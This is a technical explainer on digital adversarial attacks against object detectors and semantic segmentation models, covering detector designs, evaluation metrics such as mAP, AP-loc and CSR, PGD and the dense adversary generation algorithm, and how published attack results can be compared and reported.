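# Digital adversarial attacks on object detection and semantic segmentation

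## What detectors and segmentation models output, and why that changes an attack

A digital adversarial attack slightly changes an image's pixel values so that a computer vision model gives a wrong answer. The altered image is called an adversarial example, and the change is called the perturbation, which is often too faint for a person to see. Researchers first found adversarial examples for classifiers, which give a whole image one label. One label is not enough for many applications, such as a driving system that has to locate pedestrians or a medical imaging tool that has to trace the outline of an organ. Object detectors draw labelled boxes around objects, and semantic segmentation models label every pixel.

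*Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2017) showed that a single method could fool both detectors and segmentation models with perturbations that people could not see. But an attack written for a classifier needs changes before it works well on either kind of model, and most of those changes follow from the form of the model's output.

### Three kinds of output

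A classifier computes one score per class for the whole image and predicts the class with the highest score. A segmentation model does the same at every pixel, so an image of height H and width W gets H × W separate classifications. The resulting map of labels doesn't distinguish individual objects of the same class, so two cars that touch in the image form one region labelled "car".

A detector returns a list whose length depends on the image. Each entry has a class, a confidence score and four numbers that define a box (the position of a corner or the centre, plus height and width). Some detectors also compute an objectness score, the model's estimate of how likely the box is to contain any object (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*).

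Xie and colleagues put all three on one footing with the idea of a recognition target, meaning one item that the model must classify. A classifier has a single recognition target, the image. In segmentation every pixel is one, and in detection every candidate box is one, including the thousands of candidates that never reach the user. (A "targeted attack" is something else: an attack that aims at a chosen wrong answer.)

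### How a detector gets from pixels to boxes

Nearly all current detectors begin with a backbone, a network that turns the image into a grid of features. The later parts, which use these features, differ between designs.

*Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) introduced a detector that works in two stages. In the first, a region proposal network (RPN) slides over the feature grid. At each position it uses nine anchor boxes, which are preset boxes in three sizes and three proportions. For each anchor, it outputs an objectness score and four corrections to the box. The best corrected boxes, called proposals, go to the second stage, which assigns each one a class and adjusts its box again.

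One-stage detectors skip the proposals. *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (Lin, Goyal and colleagues, 2017) introduced RetinaNet, which sorts every anchor directly into the object classes. Almost all of its anchors contain only background, so Lin and colleagues designed a training loss that keeps those easy cases from outweighing the rest.

Anchor-free detectors do not use preset box shapes. *Objects as Points* (Zhou, Wang and Krähenbühl, 2019) introduces CenterNet, which produces one heatmap per class. A local peak in a heatmap marks the centre of an object, and the model predicts the box's width and height from the features at that peak.

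The fourth design uses a transformer, a network in which every part of the input can influence every other part. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced DETR, which has a fixed number of prediction slots. Each slot outputs either a box with a class or "no object". During training, an algorithm pairs each true object with exactly one slot, so the model learns not to report the same object twice.

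| Design | Example | Candidates per image | Removal of duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | Faster R-CNN | about 20,000 anchors, then about 2,000 proposals | NMS on the proposals and on the final boxes |
| One-stage with anchors | RetinaNet | about 100,000 anchors | NMS |
| Anchor-free | CenterNet | 128 × 128 positions per class for a 512 × 512 image | keeps only local peaks, at most 100 per class |
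| Transformer | DETR | 100 slots | learned in training |

Once a detector has scored its candidate boxes, it discards those below a score threshold. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) then keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every box that overlaps it too strongly, and repeats this with the next-highest box left. *NMS Strikes Back* (2022) explains that detectors built on regions or anchors need this step because their training marks several candidates as correct for the same object. DETR does not need it. When Carion and colleagues added NMS after the last layers, accuracy fell slightly because NMS deleted correct boxes.

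The labels for these designs are less precise than the table suggests. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) classifies DETR as a one-stage anchor-free detector. *NMS Strikes Back* presents DETA, a transformer detector that uses the older style of training and NMS. So anyone testing a "transformer detector" should check whether NMS runs at the end.

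### Scoring the output: IoU, mIoU and mAP

Overlap is usually measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area that two regions share divided by the area that they cover together. Two boxes of 100 × 100 pixels, one shifted 10 pixels to the right of the other, share 90 × 100 = 9,000 pixels and together cover 11,000, so their IoU is 0.82. With a shift of 20 pixels, the IoU is 8,000/12,000, or 0.67. Ren and colleagues set the NMS threshold for proposals at 0.7, so NMS would remove the lower-scoring box from the first pair and keep both boxes in the second.

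For segmentation, the mean IoU (mIoU) is the IoU between the predicted and true regions of each class, usually computed over a whole test set, averaged over the classes. It can differ greatly from pixel accuracy, the share of pixels labeled correctly. If a street scene has 9,900 road pixels and 100 pedestrian pixels, and the model labels every pixel "road", pixel accuracy is 99%. The IoU is 0.99 for road and 0 for pedestrian, so the mIoU is just under 0.5.

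The standard metric for detection is mean average precision (mAP). The evaluator goes through the boxes of one class from highest confidence to lowest. A box counts as correct if its IoU with a true object of that class reaches a threshold, often 0.5, and no earlier box has matched that object. Precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects found so far. The area under the precision-recall curve is the average precision for the class, and the mean over classes is the mAP.

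Say an image contains two dogs and the detector returns three dog boxes, which in descending order of score are correct, wrong and correct. Precision is 1 for the first half of the recall range and 2/3 for the second half, which gives an average precision of 0.83. An attack that removes the third box lowers the average precision to 0.5.

The meaning of "mAP" varies. Nguyen and colleagues use it only for an average over several IoU thresholds. This average is also the main score on COCO, a standard detection dataset, where papers often call it "AP". Work on the older PASCAL VOC dataset generally uses "mAP" for the score at a single threshold of 0.5. DETR with its smaller backbone scored 42.0 on the COCO average and 62.4 at the single threshold, so a reported fall in mAP is hard to interpret without knowing which measure the testers used.

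### The attack in one formula

An attacker who could change the image without limit could paint over it, so researchers set a budget, written ε (epsilon). In most of this literature, ε is the largest change allowed to any one pixel value, which is a limit on the l-infinity norm of the perturbation. A common setting is 8/255, which allows a pixel value of 100 on the usual 0 to 255 scale to become anything from 92 to 108.

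Anyone testing an attack also has to state what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker can compute the model's gradients, which measure how a small change to each pixel value would alter the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, or nothing. The attacker can then build the perturbation on a surrogate, a model they do have, and rely on transfer, the effect that a perturbation built on one model has on another. Some authors add a "grey-box" category for partial knowledge, but its boundary is vague. Winter and colleagues cite the same attack, EBAD, as an example of both black-box and grey-box work.

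The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the reference method for classifiers. It repeats one update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x,\epsilon}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

- $x$ is the original image and $x^{t}$ the altered image after $t$ steps.
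- $y$ is the correct answer: a label, a map of labels, or a list of boxes with classes.
- $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from $y$.
- $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, with one entry per pixel value.
- $\mathrm{sign}$ keeps only the plus or minus of each entry, so every pixel value with a nonzero gradient moves by the same amount.
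- $\alpha$ is that amount, the step size.
- $\Pi_{x,\epsilon}$ is the projection: it clips each pixel value back to within ε of the original. Implementations also clip to the valid range of pixel values.

PGD changes the image to raise the loss while keeping the model's weights fixed, whereas training changes the weights to lower it. With a limit of ε = 8/255 and a step size of α = 2/255, a pixel value that moves in the same direction at every step reaches the limit in four steps. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older attack, takes a single step of size ε.

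The update has the same form for every type of model. For segmentation, $L$ can be the usual training loss, cross-entropy, averaged over all pixels. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true class. For detection, $L$ can be the sum of the terms that Winter and colleagues list for errors in class, box position and objectness.

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better, but their evidence came from classifiers of small images, each with a single label to change. Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026) report in *TsallisPGD* that plain PGD converges slowly on segmentation models and can need hundreds of steps. They add that early PGD results led researchers to believe,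 wrongly, that segmentation models are inherently more robust than classifiers.

### Why attacks on classifiers do not carry over directly

One perturbation has to change a very large number of decisions. Segmenting a 500 × 500 image takes 250,000 decisions, one per pixel. For detection, two opposite corners fix a box, so the number of possible boxes grows with the square of the number of pixels, as Xie and colleagues point out. This image has about 15.7 billion possible boxes, although a detector scores only a tiny fraction of them.

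An attack on a segmentation model can waste effort on pixels that are already misclassified. An attack on a classifier can stop at the first wrong label, but in segmentation the loss is summed over all pixels, including the misclassified ones, and *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (2023) shows that these can have the largest gradients under cross-entropy. PGD follows the sign of the summed gradient, so in the worst case the pixels that are still correct never flip. *SegPGD* (2022) therefore splits the loss into one part for correct pixels and another for wrong ones.

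In a two-stage detector, changing the image also changes the set of candidate boxes, called proposals. Xie and colleagues found that an attack could make the network misclassify the proposals from the clean image and still fail, because the perturbed image produced new proposals that the network classified correctly. Their attack, dense adversary generation, therefore works on a much denser set of proposals.

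Thresholding and NMS pass no useful gradient back to the image, because a small drop in a box's score has no effect on the final list until it is enough to remove the box. Attackers therefore usually compute their loss on the raw scores and boxes before these steps, although a higher loss there does not guarantee a different final list. For Faster R-CNN, the joint training code that Ren and colleagues released also ignores the gradient through the proposal coordinates, so an attack that reuses such code gets only an approximate gradient.

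An attack on a detector or segmentation model can partly succeed, whereas a classifier's label is either right or wrong. A detector can miss an object, mislabel it or misplace its box. A segmentation attack can change some pixel labels and not others, so judging its success requires a chosen cut-off. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (2024) gives 99% of pixel labels wrong as an example. Partial success also means that a common black-box attack on classifiers, which starts from heavy noise and reduces it while the label stays wrong, doesn't carry over to segmentation. *Delving into Decision-based Black-box Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (2024) reports that the mIoU rises again as the noise shrinks.

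Each output also depends on distant parts of the image. Segmentation models use neighbouring pixels and the wider scene to smooth or correct local predictions, and *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (2026) argues that an attack is less effective if it ignores this smoothing. In DETR, every prediction can draw on the whole image. When Carion and colleagues removed the encoder layers that relate distant regions to one another, accuracy on large objects fell by 6 points. An attacker can in principle exploit this dependence by changing the background to alter the label of a distant object.

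## Setting the goal, the size limit and the measure of success

PGD raises a loss, and a higher loss can mean missed objects, phantom objects, wrong labels or misplaced boxes. Before running an attack, a tester has to decide which of these failures matters for the system being tested. *TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020) gives two examples. In tumour detection, finding the tumour arguably matters more than the exact position of its box, which a person can correct by hand. A robot that grasps objects needs accurate boxes, because even a slight shift can make it miss its grip.

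### The possible outcomes

A vanishing attack removes true detections, so its most direct measure is the false negative rate, the share of true objects that the detector misses. Some papers instead report a "blind degree", a misleading name because the number falls as the attack gets stronger. Nguyen and colleagues define it at image level as the share of images in which the detector still finds at least one object above a score threshold, and at instance level as the average number of such objects per image.

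A fabrication attack creates phantom boxes. The obvious measure of its success is the false positive rate, which has two definitions. Winter and colleagues divide the false boxes by all predicted boxes, while Nguyen and colleagues divide them by false positives plus true negatives. The second definition works for a classifier, but a detector has no natural count of true negatives, because nobody can list all the absent objects that it correctly left out. Counting phantom boxes per image avoids this problem.

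A mislabelling attack keeps the box and changes the class. This raises both error rates, because the wrong label counts as a false detection and the true object counts as missed. Other attacks shift the boxes and keep the labels. Many attacks aim only to make the output wrong, which both surveys call "random output". The fall in mAP is a reasonable measure of success for these.

Finally, an attack can slow the detector down, usually by flooding NMS with boxes. Accuracy scores don't measure this directly, so the tester has to time the detector on stated hardware. Nguyen and colleagues put the minimum for traffic monitoring at 10 frames per second. An attack that pushed processing above 100 milliseconds per image would make the detector too slow for this use, even if every box stayed correct.

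The choice of measure is simpler for segmentation. If any wrong label will do, testers report the fall in mIoU, which depends on whether they compute it per image or over the whole test set. If the attacker wants a particular label in a particular region, *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction* (Cai, Tan and Asif, 2023) uses the pixel success ratio, the percentage of pixels in that region that take the desired label. This ratio ignores damage outside the region, so an attack that corrupts the whole map can score as well as one that changes only the target region.

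### Ten dogs and forty phantoms

Suppose an image contains ten dogs and the detector finds all of them, so the average precision (AP) for "dog" is 1. An attack then makes the detector miss five of the dogs. Precision stays at 1 up to a recall of 0.5, the highest recall the detector now reaches, so AP falls to 0.5.

Now suppose that all ten dogs stay and the attack adds forty phantom dogs, each scoring below every true box. AP is still 1, because recall reaches 1 before the first phantom enters the ranking. Yet four out of five boxes are false, and a person looking at the output would call it useless.

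If the phantoms all score above the true boxes, AP drops to 0.2. All forty phantoms are counted first, and precision peaks at 10/50 when the last true box is counted. Evaluators smooth the curve by using, at each recall level, the best precision reached there or later, so precision is set to 0.2 at every level. If the phantoms rank between the fifth and sixth true boxes, AP is 0.6.

In a real test, the low-scoring phantoms do slightly more harm because the evaluator pools the boxes from all images before sorting them. Say a second image contains ten hard-to-see dogs, and the detector finds them all but scores them below the phantoms. The pooled AP is then 0.67, although neither image would lose any AP on its own.

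AP depends on the order of the scores, not their size, so it can also hide a vanishing attack. If an attack lowers every dog's score from about 0.9 to about 0.2 without changing the order, AP stays at 1 as long as the evaluator keeps low-scoring boxes. But a product that displays only boxes above 0.5 would show no dogs. A tester should therefore also count missed and phantom objects at the deployed system's score threshold.

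### AP-loc and the classification success ratio

A fall in mAP also doesn't reveal whether the detector lost the objects or only their names. Winter and colleagues propose two further measures. AP-loc is average precision computed as if all classes were one, so a dog labelled "cat" still counts as found. The classification success ratio (CSR) is the share of all true objects that the detector both finds and labels correctly:

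$$\mathrm{CSR} = \frac{\sum_{c=1}^{C} TP_c}{N_{GT}}$$

Here $C$ is the number of classes, $TP_c$ is the number of objects of class $c$ with a correct box and a correct label, and $N_{GT}$ is the number of true objects in the dataset. For each true object, the evaluator takes the highest-scoring box whose IoU with the object exceeds the threshold (0.5 in the paper's tests) and checks its class. If a dog has a "dog" box scoring 0.6 and a "cat" box scoring 0.7, it counts as a failure under CSR, but the "dog" box still counts as a correct detection in the AP for "dog".

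The table applies these measures to the ten dogs.

| Output after the attack | Boxes | AP for "dog" | AP-loc | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Five dogs vanish | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Forty phantoms, all scoring below the dogs | 50 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Forty phantoms, all scoring above the dogs | 50 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Five dogs become "cat" | 10 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Five boxes shift until their IoU is below 0.5 | 10 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.5 |

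CSR depends partly on localisation, although Winter and colleagues describe it as independent of localisation failures. Its denominator includes objects the detector misses, so five missed dogs lower it as much as five mislabelled ones. A low CSR points to mislabelling only when AP-loc has stayed high.

Together, the two measures distinguish well between real attacks. Winter and colleagues ran four of them against YOLOv3, a one-stage, anchor-based detector. EBAD, by Cai, Tan and Asif, uses several surrogates to give one object a chosen wrong label. CAA does the same but also relabels or adds other objects so that the false label fits the scene. OSFD distorts the features the detector relies on, and Phantom Sponges is a universal perturbation that creates phantom boxes. The table shows the fall in each score as a percentage of its value on clean images.

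| Attack on YOLOv3 | mAP | AP-loc | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA, ε = 30 | 92.1% | 52.1% | 67.8% |
| OSFD, built on YOLOv3 | 91.3% | 93.5% | 70.2% |
| EBAD, ε = 30, built on YOLOv3 | 74.5% | 19.5% | 51.0% |
| Phantom Sponges | 16.0% | 10.1% | 11.4% |

EBAD cut CSR by 51.0% but AP-loc by only 19.5%, so the detector still found most objects but mislabeled many of them. CAA left an AP-loc of 38.1 out of 100 and OSFD left 5.2, although the two attacks look equally strong by mAP alone.

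Under OSFD, CSR was still 25.6%, so at least a quarter of the objects had a correct box. If those boxes had scored higher than the false ones, AP-loc would have been at least 25. OSFD must therefore have produced many false or duplicate boxes with high scores, as well as hiding objects.

Phantom Sponges barely registers on any of these measures. Winter and colleagues attribute this to its design, since a universal perturbation is usually weaker and this one tries to preserve the true detections. The ranking effect in the dog example could be another reason. Neither AP-loc nor CSR measures how many boxes the attack added or how much it slowed the detector, which were its actual goals. (Anyone who consults the original results should skip the AP-loc and CSR figures for Mask R-CNN. They are identical to those for another detector, FCOS, in every column, apparently by mistake.)

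Bolya and colleagues sort errors more finely, into six types: wrong class, poor position, both at once, duplicate, background taken for an object, and missed object. Their toolbox corrects one type at a time, always starting from the detector's original output, and records how much AP would rise. The standard COCO tool instead corrects the types cumulatively, which exaggerates the effect of later ones. Background errors come second to last, so a tester who used the COCO tool on a fabrication attack would probably overstate the damage from phantom objects.

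An error's type doesn't show which part of the detector failed, though. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) reports that most of the errors TIDE classes as localization errors come from the classifier.

### Why success rates from different papers do not compare

Many papers report an attack success rate instead of a fall in mAP, but each sets its own conditions for success.

For EBAD, Cai and colleagues pick one object per image and choose a target class that the detector did not find in the clean image. They count the attack as a success if the detector then reports the target class in a box whose IoU with the object's region is above 0.3. *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection* (Cai, Xie and colleagues, 2022) uses the same test for CAA. As described, the test doesn't require the original detection to disappear, so a "sofa" box drawn over a television counts even if the detector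 still reports the television.

Vanishing attacks need a different rule. Winter and colleagues report that the work on the ASC attack counts a detection as correct if its IoU is above 0.5 and its score exceeds a threshold that varies with the detector. Raising the score threshold makes more objects count as "vanished" without any change to the attack. The IoU threshold also affects the count, since two 100 × 100 pixel boxes offset horizontally by 40 pixels have an IoU of 0.43, which passes at 0.3 and fails at 0.5.

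Success rates can also be counted per image or per object. Nguyen and colleagues cite DPAttack, a vanishing attack for which an image counts as a success only if no boxes remain. If five of the ten dogs in an image vanish, the success rate is 0% by that rule and 50% if objects are counted.

The published results for EBAD on Faster R-CNN differ widely, even though all three groups allowed a change of 10/255 and used Faster R-CNN as a surrogate, which gave the attack access to its gradients.

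- Cai, Tan and Asif report a success rate of 86.0% on images from PASCAL VOC.
- Winter and colleagues, also on VOC, found that mAP fell from 79.3 to 28.9, a relative drop of 64%.
- Nguyen and colleagues measured a relative drop of 22.55% on COCO.

The first figure is a different quantity from the other two, which are both drops in mAP. The gap between those two is harder to explain, but the datasets and experimental set-ups differed. Nguyen and colleagues left success rates out of their evaluation for this reason, and fixed the perturbation budget at 10/255 and the number of queries at ten. That makes the comparison fairer, but they acknowledge that it penalises attacks designed for long runs. Some earlier work allowed between 5,000 and 100,000 queries.

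### What epsilon limits

The budget ε causes similar trouble. In EBAD it is a limit on the total change, as in standard PGD, and when Winter and colleagues ran the attack with ε = 10, the largest change was exactly 10 in every image. (These papers often write 10 for 10/255.)

In the update formula that Cai and colleagues give for CAA, ε is the step size. Each step moves every pixel value by ε, and no projection keeps the total change within a limit, so five steps of 10 in the same direction would add up to 50. Their results section nevertheless lists 10, 20 and 30 as total limits. In Winter and colleagues' runs with ε = 10, the largest change averaged 43.5, so comparing EBAD and CAA "at ε = 10" does not compare perturbations of equal size.

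The only safe way to determine the size of an attack's changes is to measure the finished images, because the ε setting can differ from the size of the actual change. OSFD run with ε = 5 produced a change of 7. In Phantom Sponges, ε = 70 controls the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of all squared changes), and the largest single change averaged 90.

### How visible the change is

The largest change to any pixel value is also a poor measure of what a person would notice. A change of 10 in one pixel and a change of 10 in every pixel have the same l-infinity norm. Winter and colleagues therefore add two perceptual measures. SSIM compares the brightness, contrast and local structure of two images, and equals 1 when they are identical. LPIPS passes both images through a trained network and measures the distance between the resulting features, so a lower value means the images look more alike.

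| Attack | Largest change (of 255) | L2 norm | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBAD, ε = 10 | 10 | 4,224 | 0.86 | 0.11 |
| CAA, ε = 10 | 43.5 | 4,797 | 0.84 | 0.13 |
| OSFD, ε = 5, built on YOLOv3 | 7 | 8,256 | 0.81 | 0.20 |
| Phantom Sponges, ε = 70 | 90 | 9,746 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| CAA, ε = 30 | 56.1 | 9,464 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| EBAD, ε = 30 | 30 | 12,339 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| EBAD, ε = 50 | 50 | 20,282 | 0.37 | 0.62 |

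OSFD has the smallest l-infinity change in the comparison, but its LPIPS is 0.19 (0.20 in the detailed results), compared with 0.11 for EBAD at ε = 10. Winter and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the l-infinity norm is a poor measure of how visible a change is.

The OSFD comparison is weaker than it looks, however. OSFD resizes the image during the attack, and Winter and colleagues measured the largest change at that size but computed the other three values after resizing the image back. VOC images are at most 500 pixels on a side, so they have at most 750,000 colour values, and a change of 7 in every one gives an L2 norm of about 6,060. The reported average is 8,256, so part of the difference must come from the resizing, which may also have raised the LPIPS. Comparing CAA with EBAD gives cleaner evidence for the same point. At ε = 30, CAA has nearly twice EBAD's largest change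 but a lower LPIPS.

Winter and colleagues suggest the L2 norm as a better constraint for future attacks because it follows LPIPS more closely. The match is only rough, since Phantom Sponges has a higher L2 norm than CAA at ε = 30 but a lower LPIPS.

They looked at examples and judged that perturbations with an average LPIPS below 0.2 were hardly visible and that those above 0.3 left visible artefacts. They present this as an observation, not a tested threshold. LPIPS also varies widely between images. For EBAD at ε = 10, the mean is 0.11 and the standard deviation is 0.07, so some images in a "hardly visible" set may look clearly altered.

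If a person will look at the images, the visibility of the perturbation matters, and a tester should report LPIPS and inspect the worst cases. If the images go straight from a camera into software, the l-infinity limit is mainly a convention for comparing results with other work, so it has to match the limit used in that work.

### What a test report must state

A reader can interpret a robustness result only if the report gives the following:

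- **Goal:** the intended outcome and, for a targeted attack, how the tester chose the objects and the false labels.
- **Model and data:** the exact weights, the dataset, the number of images and the score on clean images. Nguyen and colleagues warn that software frameworks supply different weights for the same architecture and sometimes update them.
- **Accuracy:** mAP before and after the attack, with its IoU threshold or range. For detectors, AP-loc and CSR belong beside it, along with the numbers of missed and phantom objects at the score threshold used in practice.
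- **Success rate, if any:** whether it counts images or objects, the IoU and score thresholds, and whether the original detection has to disappear.
- **Size of the change:** the norm, the pixel scale, whether ε limits each step or the total, and the largest change measured in the finished images, with the image size at which the tester measured it.
- **Effort:** what the attacker knew, the number of steps and queries, and the time per image.
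- **A noise baseline:** the score under random noise of the same size, which Nguyen and colleagues include in their transfer tests. If random noise does nearly as much damage, the attack has shown little beyond a general sensitivity to noise.

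## Attacking many targets at once: dense adversary generation and region proposals

An attacker has to find one change to the image that alters thousands of separate decisions. Xie and colleagues (2017) did this with dense adversary generation (DAG), which assigns a wrong label to every pixel or candidate box and works on all of them together. *Robust Adversarial Perturbation on Deep Proposal-based Models* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2018) introduced R-AP, which attacks two-stage detectors by corrupting the region proposals on which the final labels depend, ignoring the labels themselves. Newer attacks have overtaken both, but anyone who attacks a two-stage detector still faces the problems that DAG and R-AP tried to solve.

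### The DAG algorithm

DAG starts by choosing the wrong labels. For each image it draws a random permutation of the classes in which no class keeps its own label. A target $t_n$ with true label $l_n$ gets the wrong label $l'_n$ that the permutation assigns to its class, so all the "dog" pixels in one image might aim at "train". The loss to minimise is a sum over the N targets in the image X:

$$L = \sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[f_{l_n}(X, t_n) - f_{l'_n}(X, t_n)\right]$$

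Here $f_c(X, t_n)$ is the network's score for class $c$ at target $t_n$, before softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Each term is the true class's score minus the assigned wrong class's score.

At every iteration $m$, DAG finds the active set $T_m$, which contains only the targets that the network still classifies correctly. It adds up the gradients for those targets and leaves out the rest:

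$$r_m = \sum_{t_n \in T_m}\left[\nabla_X f_{l'_n}(X_m, t_n) - \nabla_X f_{l_n}(X_m, t_n)\right]$$

It then rescales the result so that its largest entry has size γ = 0.5, and adds it to the image:

$$r'_m = \frac{\gamma}{\|r_m\|_\infty}\, r_m, \qquad X_{m+1} = X_m + r'_m$$

On the 0 to 255 pixel scale, no value changes by more than half a grey level per iteration. The loop ends when the active set is empty, or after 200 iterations for segmentation and 150 for detection.

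### One iteration by hand

A toy network labels each pixel in a strip of four grey pixels as "dog" or "cat". With only two classes, the permutation has to swap them. At each pixel, the lead of "dog" over "cat" rises by 0.4 for every grey level added to that pixel and by 0.2 for every grey level added to a direct neighbour. At a cat pixel, the true class is "cat", so its lead over "dog" falls by the same amounts.

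| Pixel | True label | Lead of the true class | After iteration 1 | After iteration 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dog | 0.30 | 0.03 | −0.17 |
| 2 | dog | 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| 3 | cat | 0.20 | 0.17 | −0.08 |
| 4 | dog | −0.60 | −0.50 | −0.30 |

Pixel 4 is already wrong, so the active set contains pixels 1, 2 and 3. The entries of $r$ are:

- Pixel 1: darkening it by one level cuts the lead at pixel 1 by 0.4 and at pixel 2 by 0.2, which gives −0.6.
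- Pixel 2: darkening it cuts the leads at pixels 1 and 2 by 0.2 and 0.4 but raises the lead at pixel 3 by 0.2, which gives −0.4.
- Pixel 3: brightening it cuts the lead at pixel 3 by 0.4 and raises the lead at pixel 2 by 0.2, which gives +0.2.
- Pixel 4: brightening it cuts the lead at pixel 3 by 0.2, which gives +0.2.

The largest entry has size 0.6, so DAG multiplies every entry by 0.5/0.6 and changes the four pixels by −0.50, −0.33, +0.17 and +0.17. Pixel 2 flips to "cat". Pixel 3 hardly moves, because the darkening that helps at pixels 1 and 2 works against it.

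In the second iteration, only pixels 1 and 3 are active. The sum is (−0.4, 0, +0.4, +0.2), and the rescaled change is (−0.50, 0, +0.50, +0.25). This change leaves all four pixels misclassified, so the attack stops. In total, it has changed no pixel by more than one grey level.

The toy case also shows how the active set helps the attack. If pixel 4 had stayed in the first sum, the entries for pixels 3 and 4 would have been 0 and −0.2, and the lead at pixel 3 would have grown from 0.20 to 0.30, making that pixel harder to flip. Xie and colleagues give a more practical reason for using the active set, which is that it shrinks quickly and saves computation. Later segmentation attacks such as SegPGD and CosPGD weight the pixels instead of dropping some.

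### What DAG does not guarantee

DAG keeps a target in the active set only while the network classifies it correctly, so a target drops out as soon as it receives any wrong label. A dog pixel assigned the label "train" may become "cat" first and stay there. If a later step makes it "dog" again, it rejoins the set. The assigned labels therefore guide the perturbation but may not match the final predictions, and an attacker who needs an exact label map has to change the stopping rule.

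DAG also lacks PGD's projection step, which keeps the total change within a budget, so 200 steps of half a grey level could in principle move a pixel value by 100. In practice the runs were much shorter, averaging between 32 and 54 iterations depending on the network. In the example that Xie and colleagues print, no value changed by as much as 10.

Their average measure of visibility was at most 0.003 for a single perturbation, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. This is a root-mean-square change of about 0.4 grey levels per colour value. An ordinary 8-bit image file stores whole grey levels, so saving the image rounds away many of these small changes. A tester should therefore run the model on the saved file as well as on the unrounded array.

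### When the candidates change with the image

In segmentation the targets are fixed, but a two-stage detector generates new proposals for the perturbed image. Suppose the RPN proposes a box around a dog, and the attack makes the second stage label that box "sofa". On the perturbed image, the RPN may propose a box eight pixels further left. The attack was not optimized against this box, so the second stage may well label it "dog".

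The detector still finds the object if even one correct box remains. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019) explains that if an attack fools only one candidate, NMS picks another to represent the object. The attack therefore has to fool every candidate that overlaps the object, including those the detector has not generated yet.

DAG deals with this by attacking a much denser set of boxes. Xie and colleagues raised the IoU threshold of the RPN's NMS step from 0.70 to 0.90, which increased the average number of proposals per image from about 300 to about 3,000. If two 100 × 100 pixel boxes are offset horizontally, a threshold of 0.70 deletes the lower-scoring one when the offset is 17 pixels or less, while 0.90 deletes it only when the offset is 5 pixels or less. The surviving boxes lie much closer together, so a new proposal on the perturbed image will probably fall within a few pixels of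 one that the attack has already made the detector misclassify.

DAG then keeps only the proposals whose IoU with a true object is above 0.1 and whose confidence for that object's class is above 0.1. It does not try to create phantom objects in empty parts of the image.

The dense set is a heuristic because it relies on errors spreading from one box to its neighbours, which is not guaranteed. The evidence for it is that mAP under attack fell as Xie and colleagues raised the threshold, although the attack then needed more iterations. An attacker needs to change the threshold only in their own copy of the detector. If the implementation also caps the number of proposals, as many do, the attacker has to raise that cap too, or most of the extra boxes never reach the second stage.

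*ShapeShifter* (2018), an attack that used printed stop signs, handled the moving proposals more directly by rerunning the RPN at every iteration and treating the resulting boxes as constants for that step. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes DAG as using both the 0.90 threshold and proposals from the current perturbed image. Two programs called DAG can therefore differ in how they choose their targets.

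### Results on the attacked networks

Xie and colleagues tested DAG with full access to each network. For segmentation they used the fully convolutional network (FCN), an early design, on 736 images from PASCAL VOC. For detection they used Faster R-CNN on the 4,952 test images of VOC 2007. Each network used AlexNet, ZFNet or the deeper VGG-16 as its backbone. They scored segmentation by mIoU and detection by mAP.

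| Network | Clean | DAG | DAG, rows and columns shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCN, AlexNet | 48.04 | 3.98 | 48.04 |
| FCN, VGG-16 | 65.49 | 4.09 | 65.47 |
| Faster R-CNN, ZFNet, trained on VOC 2007 | 58.70 | 3.61 | 58.33 |
| Faster R-CNN, ZFNet, trained on VOC 2007 and 2012 | 61.07 | 1.95 | 60.94 |
| Faster R-CNN, VGG-16, trained on VOC 2007 | 69.14 | 5.92 | 68.68 |
| Faster R-CNN, VGG-16, trained on VOC 2007 and 2012 | 72.07 | 3.36 | 71.97 |

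The last column is a good control because shuffling a perturbation's rows and columns destroys its pattern but keeps the same values, and so the same size under any norm. The shuffled perturbations lowered scores by less than half a point in every case, so the damage comes from the pattern rather than the size.

The segmentation attack may have been even more complete than an mIoU of 4% suggests, because the remaining score could come almost entirely from background pixels that DAG never tried to change. Xie and colleagues say in a footnote that, to keep the code simple, they did not attack targets whose true class is "background". VOC has 20 object classes plus background, so if every object class fell to an IoU of zero and background kept an IoU of 0.86, the mIoU would be 0.86/21, or 4.1%.

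Two of their other interpretations have weaker support. They note that the detectors with more training data lost more accuracy, which is true of both pairs in the table, but two pairs are weak evidence. They also conclude that detectors are generally harder to attack than segmentation networks because detectors have many more possible targets. The iteration counts give this mixed support. DAG needed an average of 47 iterations for Faster R-CNN with ZFNet and 32 for FCN with AlexNet, but with the VGG-16 backbone it needed 41 for the detector and 54 for the segmentation network.

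### Transfer, and what summing perturbations adds

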